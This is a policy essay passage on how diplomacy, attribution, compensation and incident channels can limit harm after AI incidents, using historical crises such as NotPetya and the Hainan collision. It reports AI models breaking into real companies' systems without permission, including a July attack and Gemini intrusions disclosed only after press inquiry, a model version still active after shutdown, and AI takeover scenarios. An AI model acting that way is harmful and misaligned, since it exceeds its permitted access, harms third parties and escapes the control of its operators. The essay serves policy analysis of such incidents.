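On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. It crashed within minutes and killed nobody. India took two days to announce that the launch was an accident. Pakistan had already held back by then, but the announcement probably made its restraint easier to defend at home. India refused Pakistan's request for a joint investigation and dismissed three officers five months later.

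The missile's flight was a technical event, but the danger that Pakistan would retaliate was a separate political crisis that left much more time to respond. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, warns that an AI failure could start such a crisis. American officials have a similar concern. Bessent said in November that the new dialogue with China should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*.

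The time available for diplomacy depends partly on what the victim loses by waiting. A government whose tax office has lost its computers can retaliate just as well a month later. But a government that has lost its radars may fear that an invasion is next and feel that it has only minutes to act.

The collision between an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter on 1 April 2001 shows how slow diplomacy can settle a crisis. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died, and China detained the 24 Americans aboard the spy plane after it made an emergency landing on Hainan. China demanded an apology, but the United States blamed Wang for the collision and saw nothing to apologise for. Calls went unanswered on the first day, and the two governments then spent most of the next eleven days looking for words that both could accept.

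American officials moved from "regret" to "sorry" and finally to "very sorry". On 11 April the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, signed a letter saying that the United States was very sorry for Wang's death, and very sorry that its plane had landed without verbal clearance. The letter did not accept blame for the collision, but it set a date for talks about the cause. The Chinese government published a translation that sounded closer to an apology, while the American government told Americans that it had not apologised. China released the crew but kept the aircraft until July and returned it in pieces.

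The settlement worked because it put off the question of who had caused the collision. A faster telephone line would not have produced the wording much sooner, because each government first had to find out what the other could present as a success. The case is weaker evidence that diplomacy prevented a fight, since neither side seems to have wanted one.

The two militaries already had an agreement to consult each other about safety at sea. It had not prevented the collision, but in September 2001 they held a special meeting under it to discuss how to avoid another. Godek and Elmgren model their proposed AI dialogue on that agreement. The dialogue would include a joint review after each incident.

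### NotPetya and the question of blame

On 27 June 2017 attackers hid a destructive program, later named NotPetya, in an update to tax software that many Ukrainian companies used. It spread by stealing passwords and exploiting flaws in Windows. One Ukrainian bank reportedly lost its network in 45 seconds. Within hours the program had spread around the world through multinational companies with offices in Ukraine. The program demanded a ransom, but victims who paid could not recover their files. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers. The White House later estimated the total damage at more than 10 billion dollars.

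Governments responded far more slowly.

| Date | Response | Time since the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2017 | Ukraine's security service blames Russia | 4 days |
| 15 February 2018 | Britain and the United States blame the Russian military, and several allies make similar statements | 233 days |
| 15 March 2018 | The United States imposes sanctions, partly for NotPetya | 8½ months |
| 30 July 2020 | The European Union imposes its first sanctions for cyberattacks, including on the Russian military intelligence unit it holds responsible | 3 years and 1 month |
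| October 2020 | The United States charges six Russian officers | 3 years and 4 months |

Russia denied responsibility. An accusation is harder to dismiss when several governments make it together, and each risks less retaliation than it would alone. But the accusers were mostly close allies who share intelligence, so their statements were not independent confirmations.

Experts disagree about whether any of this deterred Russia. Those who think it did can point out that no Russian cyberattack since has caused as much damage worldwide. Sceptics answer that the same military unit attacked thousands of Georgian websites in October 2019, well after the first American sanctions. In February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, its hackers disabled satellite modems across Europe, which cut off remote control of thousands of German wind turbines. The sanctions also had little effect on officers who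 keep no money in the West.

Another explanation for the lack of a second NotPetya is that the first also hit Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft, which gave the attackers their own reasons to be more careful. Nobody can count the attacks that Russia considered and dropped, so the dispute may never end. Governments have at least become quicker to assign blame. Western governments publicly blamed Russia for the satellite attack after 75 days.

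Sanctions after an AI accident would not deter a hostile plan, because there was none, though the threat of them might make companies more careful. A joint finding would be most useful if the accused country took part. American and Chinese investigators could compare logs, much as OpenAI and Hugging Face did in July. Allies can punish a culprit without its help, but they will have trouble persuading a suspicious public in Beijing that an American system attacked China by mistake.

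### Recovery, repeats and compensation

Help with recovery can arrive late and still be useful, because recovery is slow. Maersk needed about ten days to rebuild its systems, and managed that only because a power cut in Ghana had spared one copy of a crucial directory. In April 2022 criminals locked computers across Costa Rica's government. Some tax and customs systems were still down in June, so foreign experts had weeks to help. The United States and Spain were among the countries that provided assistance.

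Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, notes that a Chinese model helped defend Hugging Face, an American company, against an American model in the July attack. Xiao cites this as a reason for international cooperation. But Hugging Face did not need the Chinese government's help, because anyone could download the Chinese model.

Governments could stop defenders from using foreign models. In July Chinese officials were considering limits on foreign access to their country's most powerful models, according to AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026). Analysts also expected Beijing to ask whether Washington would restrict Chinese models that anyone can download. Diplomats would have plenty of time between emergencies to negotiate an exception for defenders. American companies could also reduce the need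 for foreign models by letting trusted responders use American ones without the guardrails that hindered Hugging Face.

A late response can also stop the same harm elsewhere if governments act together. In the Grok affair, Malaysia and Indonesia banned the chatbot, Brazil's chief prosecutor gave its owner five days to stop the sexualised images, and other authorities opened their own investigations. According to Just Security, xAI then blocked the images only in places where they were illegal, so users elsewhere could continue making them. A joint demand might have closed that gap. American free-speech law would have made agreement on adult images difficult, but child abuse images are illegal almost everywhere.

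Companies can prevent repeat incidents by telling each other what went wrong. OpenAI's disclosure in July, for example, prompted Anthropic's review. Google knew in July that its Gemini models had also broken into real companies' systems, but it disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal asked in September (Willison, 2026). Google's reason was that the models had done no harm and had stopped after identifying the targets as real. Other companies could still have learned from the incidents, so a duty to report should apply whenever a system gets in without permission, even if it causes no damage.

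Compensation gives the victim something other than revenge, and a government can pay it without admitting fault. In 1999 the United States agreed to pay China $28 million for the embassy it had bombed in Belgrade and $4.5 million to the victims and their families. China agreed to pay almost $2.9 million for damage that protesters had done to American diplomatic buildings. The payments settled the claims, although many people in China still believe the bombing was deliberate.

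Space law goes further by making a country liable for damage its satellites do on the ground, whether or not it was at fault. In January 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars and received 3 million in 1981. A no-fault rule for AI would let two governments settle a claim without agreeing on anyone's intentions. Agreeing on which country should pay would be harder than with satellites, because a satellite has a launching state, while an AI model may be built in one country, run in another and serve a customer in a third.

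Assigning blame can even make it harder for victims to get paid. After NotPetya, insurers rejected a claim of about $1.4 billion from the American drug company Merck because its policies excluded acts of war. Merck won in the New Jersey courts and reached a settlement in 2024, more than six years after the attack. If a government publicly calls an AI incident an act of war, insurers may use that statement to deny claims from the country's own companies.

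### Whether the July incidents led to the September agreement

The United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents about two months after OpenAI disclosed the July attack, but the talks began before the attack.

In early May, the US and Chinese governments were already considering official talks because powerful models might cause crises that neither was ready to manage, according to OODA Loop's *U.S. and China Pursue Guardrails to Stop AI Rivalry*. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a dialogue when they met in Beijing later that month. On 14 July, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) advised both governments on what to discuss. Reuters first reported the plan for September talks on 21 July, the day of the disclosure. Trump confirmed the report two days later and said the talks came out of the May meeting, according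 to Asia Times.

Worry about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model also motivated both governments. Bessent thought Washington was willing to talk because it was ahead, and doubted there would be any discussions if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

There is a better case that the July incidents influenced what the two sides discussed. In May, Bessent described the aim as keeping powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists. The agenda was still open on 21 July. By early September, the US wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and had suggested that laboratories in both countries share information to prevent them (Chen, 2026, *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*). Later that month, the US proposed the notification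 system.

This shift is consistent with the attack having changed officials' priorities, but does not prove it. Researchers had proposed an AI hotline by 2024, and Mythos alone could have turned officials' attention to cyberattacks. In the remarks that ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reports, the Treasury Secretary justified the proposal by the need for transparency between the two leading AI powers and did not mention the July incidents. Even if they prompted the proposal, a diplomat might leave them out to avoid drawing attention to an American company's failure.

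Without the attack, the dialogue would probably still have taken place, but the incident channel might have come later or in a vaguer form. American drafts of the agenda from before and after 21 July would help settle the question, but neither government has published any.

### Crises as openings for agreement

Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House argue that a crisis may lead governments to accept agreements they would otherwise reject. The United States and China now each put national advantage ahead of cooperation. A serious AI crisis could make doing nothing worse than compromise. It could also weaken the people who normally block new rules, but only until public attention moves on.

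Governments adopted the treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. They could build on guidelines on the subject that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published the year before. The financial crisis of 2008 led to stricter capital rules for banks and to the Financial Stability Board, which built on an existing forum.

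The other two cases produced less international change. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day. Afterwards Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but no international body had the authority to do the same. Covid-19 killed millions of people, yet governments still lack binding arrangements on matters such as sharing vaccines.

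Chatham House concludes from these cases that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules if it hurts all the major powers alike, has a clear cause, and can be handled by existing institutions with recognised authority. The July attack met few of these conditions. It mainly hurt one American company, and no international institution was responsible for handling it. An agreement to set up a channel, with few details given, is about what we would expect from this theory.

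Chernobyl fits the theory less well. The accident harmed the Soviet Union far more than the United States, and it was clear who was to blame. Other countries may have signed because they also had reactors and could imagine an accident of their own. If so, sharing a risk matters more than suffering equal harm. That would be good news for AI diplomacy, since the next runaway system could come from either country.

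The opposite view is that shocks produce bad laws or laws that do not last. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The government later used it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, until Congress ended the practice in 2015. In 2018 Congress weakened the banking rules adopted after 2008 by raising the size at which a bank automatically faced the strictest federal rules from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion, collapsed in 2023. It might have failed under the old rules too, but supervisors would have had stronger tools.

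An expiry date limits the damage from a hasty law but makes it easier for a good one to lapse. A compromise is to require a review after two years and keep the law in force unless lawmakers vote to end it.

Chatham House shares part of this concern and expects unprepared governments to end up with badly designed rules. Its evidence is also selective. Three main cases cannot show how often crises lead to good agreements, and some agreements need no disaster. For example, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had stationed one there.

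After the July attack, political interest rose quickly but achieved little. American lawmakers proposed new bills within days, according to an article on Representative Lieu's website, but none had become law by early December. The White House presented its framework for overseeing advanced models to companies in early August. The final version included no process for reporting incidents to the public, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI and Anthropic paused training of new models and then largely resumed it. It may be too early to judge, since the banking reforms took years.

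### When nothing is left to settle

All these benefits depend on people and working governments surviving the event. If it went as in the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, hardly anyone would be left to negotiate compensation or new rules. Diplomacy would also be useless if an AI system had taken control of governments.

Diplomacy can still help after some kinds of irreversible harm. No agreement can bring back people killed by an engineered disease, but governments can share vaccines and avoid a war over who released it.

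A small chance of catastrophe can still account for much of the expected harm. Suppose that over some decades the world expects 100 ordinary AI incidents costing $1 billion each, and faces a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. Each category adds $100 billion of expected harm. If late diplomacy halves the cost of every ordinary incident but does nothing about the catastrophe, it removes only a quarter of the total:

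$$\frac{0.5 \times 100}{100 + 0.01 \times 10{,}000} = 0.25$$

These numbers are invented, and ten trillion dollars is far too low an estimate of the loss from human extinction. As that estimate rises, the share of the total loss that late diplomacy can prevent shrinks towards zero. A good record of diplomacy in ordinary incidents is therefore a poor reason to neglect prevention or automatic halts.

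### Fast incidents a few weeks apart

It is harder to say whether a response is late when incidents come in a series. WannaCry struck on 12 May 2017 and NotPetya 46 days later. Both exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed in March. Neither left time for diplomacy during the attack, but Windows users had the weeks between the two to install the fix.

Many organisations installed the fix after WannaCry, but NotPetya still infected some of them. It needed only one unprotected machine to get into a network, and could then use stolen passwords to reach machines that had the fix. The response to WannaCry therefore helped prepare organisations for NotPetya, but only partly.

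Suppose an AI system carries out five equally harmful attacks, three weeks apart, each lasting ten minutes. A joint response by several governments would halve the harm of every attack after it.

| Response ready after | Attacks at full strength | Total harm, in units of one full attack |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 1 | 3 |
| Ten days | 1 | 3 |
| Five weeks | 2 | 3.5 |
| Ten weeks | 4 | 4.5 |
| Never | 5 | 5 |

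A response after ten days is as good as one after a day, because both come before the second attack. But if the attacks are only two days apart, the series ends after eight days and the ten-day response comes too late. Premise 3 becomes true again when the next incident happens before anyone has acted on the previous one.

A series also makes accidents look deliberate. Return to the example in which Beijing sees a 14 per cent chance that Washington deliberately attacked a Chinese power company. A month later it happens again. Suppose Beijing thinks that a deliberate attacker would strike again within a month half the time, while an accident would recur only 5 per cent of the time. The chance that the attacks are deliberate rises to

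$$\frac{0.14 \times 0.5}{0.14 \times 0.5 + 0.86 \times 0.05} \approx 0.62$$

If American engineers had shown Beijing the flaw between the two incidents and explained that they had not yet fixed it everywhere, Beijing might have put the chance of an accidental repeat at 40 per cent. The second incident would then have raised its suspicion only to about 17 per cent. A guilty government could offer the same explanation as cover for a campaign, so the engineers would have needed to give their Chinese counterparts evidence they could check, and they would have had a month to do so.

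The explanation would also have to include what remained unfixed. OpenAI shut down the main model behind the July attack, but found another version four days later. If Washington had assured Beijing right after the shutdown that the danger was over, and that other version had then attacked, the assurance would have looked like a lie.
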